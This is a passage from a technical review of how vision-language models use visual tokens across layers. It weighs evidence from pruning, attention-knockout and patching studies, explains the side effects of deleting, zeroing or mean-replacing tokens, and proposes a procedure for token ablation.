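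Wu and colleagues removed all the visual tokens at once at each layer and found that accuracy no longer fell beyond a certain depth. This is better evidence that the tokens have become useless than scores near zero, which don't prove it because the tokens may still matter in combination. The table shows roughly where this depth lies for general questions, drawn from benchmarks such as MME, POPE and ScienceQA, and for reading questions, drawn from TextVQA and OCRBench.

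| Model | Number of layers | General questions | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 15–16 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 20 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 20 | 34 |

For reading text, the two newer models need their visual tokens almost to the last layer, so the term "horizon" hardly applies. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models use visual tokens at greater depth. Three models are weak evidence for this, particularly because LLaVA-1.5 reads text so poorly that it has less accuracy to lose when the tokens are removed in its later layers.

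Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) provide a better comparison in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* because they tested several sizes of the same model. They removed all visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers while the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows accuracy on WeMath, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams.

| Model | Number of layers | Intact | Last 5 | Last 10 | Last 15 |
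|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 28 | 57.1 | 55.5 | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 53.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 59.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 64 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 65.8 |

Removing the visual tokens from the last five layers never lowered a score by more than 3.4 points across eight models and four benchmarks. To compare model sizes fairly, we have to look at the share of layers that keep the tokens. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL 8B lost 1.8 points when only the first 72% of its layers had the tokens, while the 32B model lost 20.4 points with the first 77%. The larger model also lost more on the other three benchmarks, and the two InternVL3.5 models show the same pattern. So within a family, the larger model seems to need visual tokens over a greater share of its layers.

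How early visual tokens can be removed also depends on the length of the answer. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that single-token answers tolerate early removal, while captions need the visual tokens until much deeper layers. Each new word of a caption may describe something that the model has not yet read from the picture. For video models, *Sparrow* (2026) found that predictions held up when all visual tokens were removed after layer 20.

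### Removing the picture while the model writes

Sammani and Deligiannis also kept every layer intact and removed all visual tokens after the model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens of its response. On WeMath, Qwen3-VL 8B dropped from 72.3% to 64.6% when they removed the visual tokens after 50 response tokens, but only to 71.7% when they removed them after 200. They suggest 200 tokens as a good general point for removal.

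This recovery occurs partly because many responses have ended by then. On HallusionBench, the 4B model's responses averaged 109 tokens, so a removal at token 200 leaves most of them unchanged. Removals at 50 tokens are more informative because they affect far more responses. On HallusionBench, they barely changed the 8B model's accuracy (73.8% before and 73.9% after). On LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles, they cut the 32B model's accuracy from 51.6% to 27.9%. The first 50 tokens can evidently contain what a model needs from the image to answer a yes-or-no question, but not to solve a puzzle that requires it to refer back to the diagram.

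### Random pruning in deep layers

If no visual token matters beyond a certain layer, it shouldn't matter which ones a pruning method keeps there. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens at different layers and found that, between layers 16 and 20, none of the established methods beat choosing tokens at random. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with 87.5% removed, random choice matched them at layer 21 on MME and at layer 24 on TextVQA.

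They then combined the two approaches, using an established method in the early layers and random pruning in the later ones. For LLaVA-1.5 with an average of 64 tokens per layer, adding random pruning to DivPrune raised the MMBench score from 54.6 to 61.3. This gain comes mostly from keeping more tokens in the early layers, rather than from the random choice. The combined method keeps 17% of the tokens up to layer 20 and 2% afterwards, while DivPrune alone keeps 11% throughout. Removing every remaining token at layer 21 instead of pruning randomly gave 61.6.

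In Qwen2.5-VL, keeping some visual tokens in the late layers helps the model read text in images. With DivPrune alone, which kept half the tokens, it scored 83.1 on TextVQA. Randomly cutting the remaining tokens to a quarter of the original number at layer 25 gave 82.8, but removing them all at layer 26 gave 75.8. The last three layers therefore still use information from the visual tokens, and a random quarter of the tokens provides nearly all of it.

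### Ranking tokens with the correct answer

Wu and colleagues also removed the 75% of tokens with the lowest scores and found that LLaVA-1.5 did better than with the whole picture. At layer 10, the gain was 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. They attribute the gain to removing distracting tokens. In one example, the high-scoring tokens lie on giraffes while the model attends to the grass, and removing the grass would force its attention back to the giraffes.

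However, the score is based on the probability of the correct answer, so it can't be used to select tokens unless that answer is already known, and a working assistant doesn't know it. Selecting tokens this way can raise accuracy even if they contain no evidence. Suppose each token pushes the model towards yes or no at random, and the pushes add up and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total push from all 576 tokens then has a standard deviation of 24 and is equally likely to be right or wrong. But the 144 tokens that push hardest towards the correct answer average 1.27 each, or 183 in total, so keeping only those tokens would make the model right almost every time.

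Real tokens carry information, and the clusters on players and giraffes suggest that the score detects some of it. But the 27.8% is what an oracle could achieve, and it doesn't show that the removed tokens were harmful. MME's yes-or-no format makes it especially easy to exploit noise in this way, which may be why the gain on TextVQA was so much smaller. A fairer test would rank tokens using the answer to one question and measure accuracy on a different question about the same object.

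### Blocking attention instead of removing tokens

Attention knockout cuts one route through the model and leaves the others open. It also changes the weights of the tokens that it doesn't block. If $s_{ij}$ is the attention score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $B$ is the set of blocked positions, each remaining position gets the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \notin B} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

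The remaining weights still add up to 1, so they grow. If the blocked tokens had received 20% of the attention, every other weight rises by a quarter.

Neo and colleagues used this method on LLaVA-1.5 with their 100 hand-picked questions. They blocked the last position, where the model computes the next word, from attending to chosen visual tokens over a range of layers. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct.

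| Tokens hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 100 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 82 |
| Object and one ring | 100 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 67 |
| Object and two rings | 100 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 91 | 68 |
| Everything except the object and one ring | 88 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 82 |

Hiding the object hurt performance most in layers 15 to 24, while hiding the rest of the image hurt it most in layers 1 to 10. Neo and colleagues infer that the model processes context in the early layers and later extracts information about the object directly at the last token position.

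Yet 67% of answers survived when the last position could not attend to the object or its ring in any layer. When Neo and colleagues replaced the same tokens before the first layer, only 13% survived. Information may also reach the answer indirectly, which would explain the difference. The question's tokens, visual tokens later in the sequence (below the object or to its right), and the first words of the reply's fixed opening, "It is a", can all still attend to the object and pass its identity on to the last position. Replacing the tokens at the input blocks all these routes.

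Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last row of visual tokens to the other visual tokens, and the model answered no fewer questions correctly, whichever range of layers they blocked. The model therefore does not need to summarise the picture in that row, although earlier research had suggested it might.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked more of the routes by preventing every position after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, this impaired naming most in the early to middle layers, earlier than in Neo and colleagues' test. This would make sense if the question's tokens attend to the object first and the last position does so later. In InternVL3.5, the effect was greatest in the middle to late layers. Blocking a single layer barely affected naming, so the model seems to gather information about an object over several layers.

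### Which layers pass the picture to the text

*VisiPruner* (2025) blocked the text in LLaVA-1.5 7B from reading any visual token over a range of layers:

| Layers blocked | GQA | MME (perception) | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 1,508 | 58.2 |
| 1–7 | 61.5 | 1,411 | 56.8 |
| 9–15 | 51.7 | 723 | 51.1 |
| 27–32 | 61.8 | 1,489 | 58.1 |

The middle layers clearly matter most, and they end about where Wu and colleagues place the horizon for general questions.

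*ViCA* (2026) identifies eight layers (0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14) where the text's access to the image matters most. Over nine benchmarks, blocking that access in every layer lowered performance by 53.8%. Blocking it only in those eight layers lowered performance by 37.0%, and blocking it only in the other layers lowered it by 6.5%. The other layers therefore have a leave-one-out effect of 6.5 points, but they contribute 16.8 points when the eight are already blocked. This means they can partly compensate for the eight, and blocking either group alone understates how much that group can contribute.

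Some words also depend on the image more than others. *From Vision to Language* (2026) gave models two candidate descriptions and blocked individual words' access to the visual input. Blocking nouns consistently had among the largest effects.

### Routes that a model can use and routes that it does use

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* shows that a knockout can be misleading even when it doesn't harm the model's performance. The study compares blocking with a swap. For the swap, it runs the model on two pictures for which the same question has different answers, then copies the hidden states of the question's tokens from the second run into the first in every layer. If the answer changes to fit the second picture, the last position was relying on the question's tokens, and if it still fits the first, the last position was relying on the visual tokens. The table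 shows the results for Qwen3-VL 4B on natural images.

| Task | Accuracy change, last position can't read image | Accuracy change, question can't read image | Answers that follow the copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 | 91.4% |
| Place of one object in the picture | +3.6 | −18.3 | 89.9% |

In the swap, 96.7% of the names matched the visual tokens, but accuracy didn't fall when the last position could not read those tokens at all. The model has a direct route for naming objects and uses the question's tokens instead when an experimenter blocks that route. The study had already shown that the question's tokens alone hold enough information to name most objects.

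The swap is also limited because it makes the two routes conflict, and the route that determines the answer in a conflict may not be the only one that contributes when they agree. The naming result comes from only 61 pairs of photographs. The route also depends on the prompt. When the question listed the possible answers, the model relied much more on the question's tokens to name synthetic shapes.

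On these naming questions, most of which came from Neo and colleagues' dataset, LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its answers when the last position couldn't attend to the object or the ring of tokens around it. Qwen3-VL lost none, even when the last position couldn't attend to any image tokens. The newer model may simply have a better way to answer without direct access to the image.

When the study swapped the visual tokens instead of the text, the model's object names still depended on those tokens late in the network. Its spatial answers depended on them only until the middle layers, after which they depended on the question's tokens. If an experimenter deletes the visual tokens at a late layer and the model still names the object, it may have switched to the fallback when they were deleted. Wu and colleagues' horizon is therefore the layer after which the model doesn't need visual tokens, though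 it may still use them.

### Late visual information that lowers accuracy

Some of the image information that a model uses in its last layers appears to do harm. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied the keys that each layer computes for the visual tokens. A token's key determines how much attention it receives, and its value holds the content it passes on. LLaVA-OneVision 7B has four sets of keys in each of its 28 layers. Across 1,000 photographs, some sets varied with the image and others stayed nearly the same. The researchers classed 42 of the 112 sets as independent of the image, with 20 in the first eight layers, 8 in the next ten and 14 in the last ten.

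They then used attention knockout to stop image information from reaching the text through these sets. The scores are F1 on POPE. F1 combines the share of present objects that a model reports with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Image-independent keys blocked | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Early layers | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle layers | 77.9 | 82.4 |
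| Late layers | 81.2 | 89.2 |

The early keys are clearly useful even though they hardly change from picture to picture. In the late layers, blocking keys that hardly change helped both models. Blocking the same number of late key sets that do vary with the picture lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score to 77.4, and blocking a random mixture gave 78.6, so the gain doesn't come from weakening late visual attention in general. Liu and colleagues conclude that these late keys lead the text to artefacts instead of useful content.

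Unlike the 27.8% gain on MME, this result doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers, because the researchers chose the keys by variance alone. It is better evidence that visual information can interfere with an answer, though the effect is only one to three points. A change in how readily the models answer yes could also contribute, because POPE consists of yes-or-no questions. The gains on four parts of MME don't rule this out, because those questions are also yes-or-no.

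Attention to the picture in later layers can also have no effect on the answer. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found that, in models that take both sound and video, the last position's attention to the video in later layers fell mostly on a few tokens with very large vectors. These tokens attract attention because their vectors are so large, and no visual information reached the answer through those layers. An attention map from a late layer could therefore highlight such tokens even though blocking them would not change the answer.

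## Side effects of deleting, zeroing and replacing visual tokens

Removing visual tokens inside the model avoids having to choose a fill for occluded pixels, but each method has side effects. Deletion shortens the sequence and can change the position numbers of the remaining tokens. Zeroing leaves a vector with a far smaller norm than any visual token the model normally receives, and mean replacement puts the same vector in many places at once. Any of these effects can change an answer even when the removed tokens held nothing relevant to it.

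### Deletion and position IDs

A visual token contains little information about its original position in the picture by the time it reaches the language model. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, trained a simple classifier on each layer of LLaVA's encoder to predict a patch's position. It was right 98.4% of the time at layer 1, 61.9% at layer 12 and 2.6% at layer 23, the layer that supplies the visual tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the same decline. After the projector, only the four corners of the picture still had a strong position signal. The language model then rebuilt the layout in its own layers, for which it has to rely largely on position IDs.

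Most open assistants use rotary position embeddings, which rotate a token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position ID. If position $i$ reads position $j$ and their IDs are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_q x_i)^\top R(p_j - p_i)\,(W_k x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, $R$ is the rotation and $d$ is the length of the rotated vectors. Only the difference between the two IDs matters.

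Suppose an experimenter deletes the twelve tokens of the bus from the earlier example, and the software numbers the remaining tokens consecutively. Every token after the bus moves back twelve places, which is half a row. A token from the middle of row 13 gets the ID that normally belongs to the token at the left edge of that row.

Chien and colleagues measured the effect of removing visual tokens on RefCOCO, where a model must draw a box around the object a phrase describes. MiniGPTv2, an open assistant that represents a picture with 256 visual tokens, scored 87.35% with all of them. Removing 1% of the tokens, or about three, reduced its score to 18.58%, but its accuracy on GQA fell only from 59.6% to 58.77%.

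The drop is too large to be explained by three missing tokens. The pruning method ranked the tokens by their similarity to the encoder's summary token and passed them to the language model in that order, so almost every remaining token got the wrong position ID.

Pruning can disturb the IDs by reordering tokens or by shifting them. Take five tokens, A to E, with the IDs 1 to 5:

| Case | Tokens in the order the model receives them | IDs after renumbering | Original IDs |
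|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A B C D E | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Reordered, none deleted | D B A E C | 1 2 3 4 5 | 4 2 1 5 3 |
| B and D deleted, order kept | A C E | 1 2 3 | 1 3 5 |
| B and D deleted, rest reordered | E A C | 1 2 3 | 5 1 3 |

Deleting B and D keeps the rest in order but halves the distance from A to C and from C to E. Deleting A and B would do less harm, because C, D, E and the question after them would all move together, changing only their distance from any text before the picture.

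To separate these effects from the loss of content, Chien and colleagues gave LLaVA all its visual tokens and changed only their position IDs, putting them in the wrong order in one test and shifting them in the other. Accuracy fell on RefCOCO in both tests but hardly changed on GQA. Wrong position IDs are therefore enough to make the model's bounding boxes less accurate, even if no visual token is missing.

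The repair is to delete the tokens without changing the IDs of the rest. The software must also use the original numbering for the question and each new word of the answer. The table shows RefCOCO accuracy in per cent with half the visual tokens deleted. The ranked method is the one described above, and the regular method keeps tokens at even intervals in their original order.

| Model | All tokens | Ranked, renumbered | Ranked, original IDs | Regular, renumbered | Regular, original IDs |
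|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 56.1 | 15.3 | 51.4 | 7.8 | 47.1 |
| MiniGPTv2 | 88.7 | 2.7 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 59.1 |
| Shikra | 87.7 | 9.4 | 49.3 | 7.8 | 80.1 |

With the ranked method, LLaVA lost 40.8 points, and restoring the original position IDs recovered 36.1, so only the remaining 4.7 can reflect missing content. The regular method keeps the tokens in order, so the loss that restoring the IDs reverses comes only from the shift in IDs. For example, if the method keeps every second token of LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid, renumbering gives the tokens left in each pair of rows the IDs of a single row, and the whole picture gets the IDs of the top half of the grid.

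Larger LLaVA models depended less on restoring the tokens' original position IDs. LLaVA-1.6 13B kept an average of 63% of its original accuracy across three versions of RefCOCO with renumbered tokens, and 86% with the original IDs.

Most benchmarks would not reveal this damage. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled all of LLaVA-1.5 7B's visual tokens. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on POPE, 0.85 on VQAv2, 2.74 on GQA and 0.33 on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, a benchmark they used to test spatial reasoning. They conclude that the model treats the picture much like an unordered bag of tokens. That fits the finding that shuffling barely affects how models name objects, but the RefCOCO results show that it can't be true of drawing boxes. Renumbering probably matters little when someone deletes an object's tokens and asks what the object is, but it may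 account for most of the effect when they ask where something is.

### What the original IDs cost

Keeping the original position IDs can lower scores on other tasks. In *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept 128 of LLaVA-1.5 7B's 576 visual tokens and compared the two ways of numbering them. MME here refers only to the benchmark's perception questions. CDPruner selects tokens that are relevant to the question and different from one another.

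| Pruning method | MME, renumbered | MME, original IDs | RefCOCO, renumbered | RefCOCO, original IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,347 | – | 55.0 |
| DivPrune | 1,364 | 1,146 | 4.2 | 38.6 |
| CDPruner | 1,340 | 1,151 | 5.4 | 44.4 |
| OTPrune | 1,370 | 1,325 | 3.1 | 21.3 |

Keeping the original IDs lowered the score more in the 13B version, where CDPruner scored 1,312 on MME with renumbered tokens and 699 with the original IDs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between IDs. Attention tends to weaken as that distance grows, and attention from the question's tokens to the visual tokens was weaker when the visual tokens kept their original IDs.

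For attribution, though, the natural comparison is with the intact model. Original IDs keep each remaining token at the same distance from the question. Renumbering pulls the tokens closer together and strengthens some connections, which may help a pruned model but adds another change to the experiment. The worse results with original IDs also came after removing 78% of the tokens, while a small object covers about 2%. On InternVL3.5 8B with DivPrune or CDPruner, original IDs gave better results on all four benchmarks in the study. They look like the better choice for attribution, at least when the deletion is small.

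Wang and colleagues' own solution uses the original IDs only in the layers where boxes depend on them (layers 7 to 21 in LLaVA-1.5 7B). With CDPruner, it scored 1,400 on MME and 45.1 on RefCOCO. This makes a better pruned model, but an experimenter who wants to change as little as possible has less reason to use it.

### What happens to a zeroed token

Zeroing keeps the sequence and its numbering intact, but a zero vector is unlike any visual token. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the norms, or lengths, of the vectors that enter the language model:

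| Model | Visual tokens, mean norm | Standard deviation | Text tokens, mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 45.58 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 25.73 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 2.21 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 2.03 | 0.80 |

A zeroed token can still receive attention. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector $x$ by a normalisation such as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

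where $D$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ is a learned scale for each coordinate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A zero vector stays zero. If the layer adds no constants of its own, every position then gives the zeroed token an attention score of zero. But a score of zero doesn't mean a weight of zero, because the weight is proportional to $e^0 = 1$.

Suppose a word of the question attends to four visual tokens, each with a score of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.25. Zeroing one of them sets its score to 0, which lowers its weight to 0.11 and raises the others to 0.30. If its original score had been −2, zeroing would have raised its weight from 0.02 to 0.11. The zeroed token would then take attention away from the others and contribute nothing, whereas a deleted token receives no attention.

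In the first layer, a zeroed visual token gives a score of zero to every position it can attend to, so it attends to all of them equally and receives an average of their content. The next normalisation scales this average up to the usual size. After one layer, the token can therefore hold a mixture of everything earlier in the sequence, including any traces of the removed object in neighbouring tokens.

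### Whether an average token is typical

Neo and colleagues chose mean replacement to preserve the usual norm of visual tokens and keep the input in-distribution. The average token is

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} e_k$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_M$ are the visual tokens of all the reference pictures.

An average of vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, because the parts that point in different directions cancel. If all tokens have the length $\ell$ and the average cosine similarity between two of them is $\rho$, then for a large number of tokens

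$$\|\bar e\| \approx \ell\sqrt{\rho}$$

Replacing visual tokens with their mean preserves the norm only if the tokens share a large common component. With a similarity of 0.9 between tokens, the mean has 95% of the usual norm, and with 0.25 it has half.

The mean norm is also not the most common norm. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of the norms is larger than their mean, which suggests that a few tokens with very large norms pull the mean up. For example, if 98% of tokens had a norm of 34 and 2% had a norm of 350, the mean (about 40) and standard deviation would be close to the measured ones, but no token would have a norm near the mean. Qi and colleagues found norms from about 10 to 1,000 in LLaVA's visual tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) also reports large outliers in other models, with some norms above 100,000.

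A vector with an average value in every coordinate can be very unusual as a whole. If vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, nearly all of them have a length close to 64, but the average vector has a length of 0. The difference is less extreme for real visual tokens because their coordinates are correlated and their means aren't zero, but there may still be no patch of any photograph that produces a token near the average.

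How much the length of a visual token's vector matters depends on the mechanism, which researchers disagree about. Qi and colleagues argue that longer vectors produce larger attention scores, which outweigh the position signal. However, some models normalise the vectors before computing attention scores, which removes their length, so length can't directly affect the scores in those models.

Li and colleagues' explanation fits the formula better. Each layer adds an update to the token's vector, and they assume the update's size doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the same update turns a short vector further than a long one. An update of length 1 at right angles turns a visual token of length 40 by 1.4 degrees, one of length 20 by 2.9 degrees and a text token of length 1.08 by 43 degrees. In the models they measured, visual tokens changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than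 text tokens. If an average token is too short, the layers will change its direction faster than a real token's, and a zeroed token has no initial direction to preserve.

Mean replacement also creates a block of identical tokens, which can mark where the object was, as it may have done in the study of spatial relations. Even a replacement with a similar meaning can change how a model distributes its attention. When *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) replaced visual tokens with the text tokens closest to them in meaning, the model's early layers attended more to those positions. The study didn't test average tokens.

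### Comparisons between replacements

No study appears to have compared all four interventions on the same object's visual tokens: deleting them, zeroing them, replacing them with a mean, and swapping in tokens from a matched picture. The closest comparisons each differ from this one in an important way.

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules at the image positions in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. They compared four replacements: a mean, zeros, random noise and the value from a randomly chosen real visual token. The mean preserved accuracy most consistently. Zeros and noise hurt accuracy more immediately, especially on ScienceQA. A real token's value sometimes did as well as the mean but was less stable.

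This suggests that zeroing adds damage of its own. But the visual tokens stayed in the sequence, so the experiment removed only the layers' processing of the picture. It also covered all image positions at once, so it cannot show what effect a small block of average tokens would have in an otherwise normal picture.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports a better result for zeroing. Its method reduces hallucinations by comparing the model's normal output with its output after all visual features are removed. On a hallucination benchmark, it scored 3.55 with zeros, 3.48 with a vector trained to represent "no visual input", 3.22 with shuffled tokens and 3.15 with noise. The paper's evidence that zeroing is not uniquely harmful is the trained vector's similar score. That conclusion may be true when the whole image is removed, but a good contrast for decoding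 need not accurately measure what the tokens contributed. The lower score for shuffled tokens is unsurprising, since shuffling leaves the objects recognisable.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested ways to help a model when no image was available. Filling all the visual positions with zeros, newline tokens, random vectors or a blank picture did not consistently improve both accuracy and calibration, but the paper's trained vectors did. Because the whole picture was missing in these tests, they don't show which replacement disturbs a model least when only part of a picture is missing.

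The clearest account of the problem comes from a text-only model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two reasons why performance drops after a replacement. The model loses the original information, and the replacement may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant $a^*$ that changes the model's output least on average:

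$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\, M(X))\bigr]$$

$M(X)$ is the normal output for the input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is the output with $a$ in place of the component's value, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The constant $a^*$ contains no information about the particular input, so if another uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from the replacement itself.

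They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to supply the correct one of two names. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacement with the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean replacement, 17.7% as much as replacement with a value from another random sentence, and 11.1% as much as zeroing. By this measure, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of the apparent effect of mean replacement and nearly nine tenths of the effect of zeroing.

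Those shares may not carry over to visual tokens, because GPT-2 small is an old text-only model and the study replaced components rather than inputs. But the method would be simple to apply by training one vector to stand in for removed visual tokens. The training questions would need a mix of answers, because if every correct answer were "yes", the trained vector might push the model towards "yes", and removing the object would then look harmless.

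### Tokens from a matched picture

A more realistic replacement comes from a second picture that differs only in the content of interest. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used pairs such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They ran the model on both, copied hidden states from the puppy run into the goat run, and measured how far this restored the answer "puppy". This technique, called activation patching, shows which layers and positions carry the difference between the two pictures. They followed Zhang and Nanda's (2024) advice for language models, which was to swap in related words instead of adding random noise, because noise can produce illusory results.

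In both LLaVA and the older assistant BLIP, the matched pairs pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, while noise pointed only to the last layers. In BLIP, pairs made by editing one picture with an image generator gave nearly the same pattern as pairs of real photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that matched pairs are more reliable, partly because their results agree with tests on text and with earlier research on language models. This agreement is reasonable evidence but not proof, since nobody knew beforehand which layers were responsible. The study also compared ways to corrupt a picture for patching, so it doesn't directly show which way of removing an object's tokens is best.

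For that purpose, the two pictures should be an original and an edited copy of the same size, so that each token has a counterpart at the same position. The experimenter replaces the tokens at the object's position with their counterparts from the copy and leaves the others unchanged. The replacement tokens have realistic norms, keep their IDs and vary from one to the next. Like a painted-in background, however, they add new evidence. For example, tokens from a picture with a lorry indicate that there is a lorry.

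### Traces of the object in other tokens

Removing an object's tokens can understate how much an answer depends on the object, because neighbouring tokens and register tokens may still carry traces of it. This leakage is one possible reason why LLaVA-1.5 still described many of the objects in Neo and colleagues' photographs after the objects' own tokens were ablated.

To measure leakage, an experimenter can occlude the object's pixels and ablate the tokens for the same region. If occlusion has the larger effect, traces elsewhere may have helped the model after the ablation. The fill could also be responsible, so it is better to build both conditions from the same edited picture. Let $v_{OO}$ be the answer's score with all tokens from the original and $v_{EE}$ the score with all tokens from the edited copy. Let $v_{EO}$ be the score with edited tokens at the object's position and original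 tokens everywhere else. Then

$$v_{OO} - v_{EE} = (v_{OO} - v_{EO}) + (v_{EO} - v_{EE})$$

The left side is the effect of occlusion. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the object's own tokens, and the second is the effect of the changes in all the other tokens once the object's tokens are gone.

If the three scores are $v_{OO} = 0.9$, $v_{EO} = 0.5$ and $v_{EE} = 0.1$, token removal accounts for only half of the total effect. A fourth score, $v_{OE}$, combines the object's original tokens with edited tokens elsewhere. If it is also 0.9, the traces affect the score only when the object's own tokens are absent.

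The second bracket includes the effect of the edit itself as well as leakage, because the encoder spreads traces of both the edit and the object. Repeating the whole test with an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture gives an estimate of the edit's effect.

### A procedure for token ablation

The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Check the software by replacing every token with itself. The output should stay the same. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), which tests whether models use visual tokens that they generate while reasoning, starts with this identity check.
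2. When deleting tokens, keep the others in order with their original IDs, and continue the original numbering through the question and the answer.
3. Use at least two operations with different side effects. Deletion with original IDs and tokens from an edited copy are a good pair, because deletion adds no content and the edited tokens leave no gap. Mean replacement can take the place of the edited tokens if no good edit is available.
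4. Apply each operation to control regions with the same number of tokens and the same shape. The bus covers a block of three by four tokens, which fits into LLaVA-1.5's grid in 462 places, so there are plenty of controls even after excluding those that overlap the bus. Scattered random tokens don't test whether a compact block is itself a signal.
5. Occlude the same region in the pixels and compare the effects.
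6. Report both directions of removal: the score without the object's tokens and the score with only those tokens, together with the scores for the intact picture and for no picture.

Keeping only the object's tokens changes the input far more than removing them, so the side effects are likely to be larger. If an experimenter deletes everything except the bus's twelve tokens and lets the software renumber those that remain, the bus's three rows of four become a single strip at the start of the top row. If the experimenter instead replaces all the other tokens with the mean, 564 of the 576 tokens are identical.

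The controls can help explain why the operations disagree. Suppose mean replacement of the bus changes the answer but deletion with original IDs does not. If average tokens in a control block also change the answer, the block of average tokens itself is probably responsible. If they don't, the average tokens may distort the answer only at the bus's position, where they conflict with traces of the bus in the surrounding tokens. Using tokens from the edited copy instead is a weaker test of this than it seems, because the surrounding tokens still come from the original picture and can cause the same conflict. Taking the surrounding ring of tokens from the edited copy as well would reduce that conflict.
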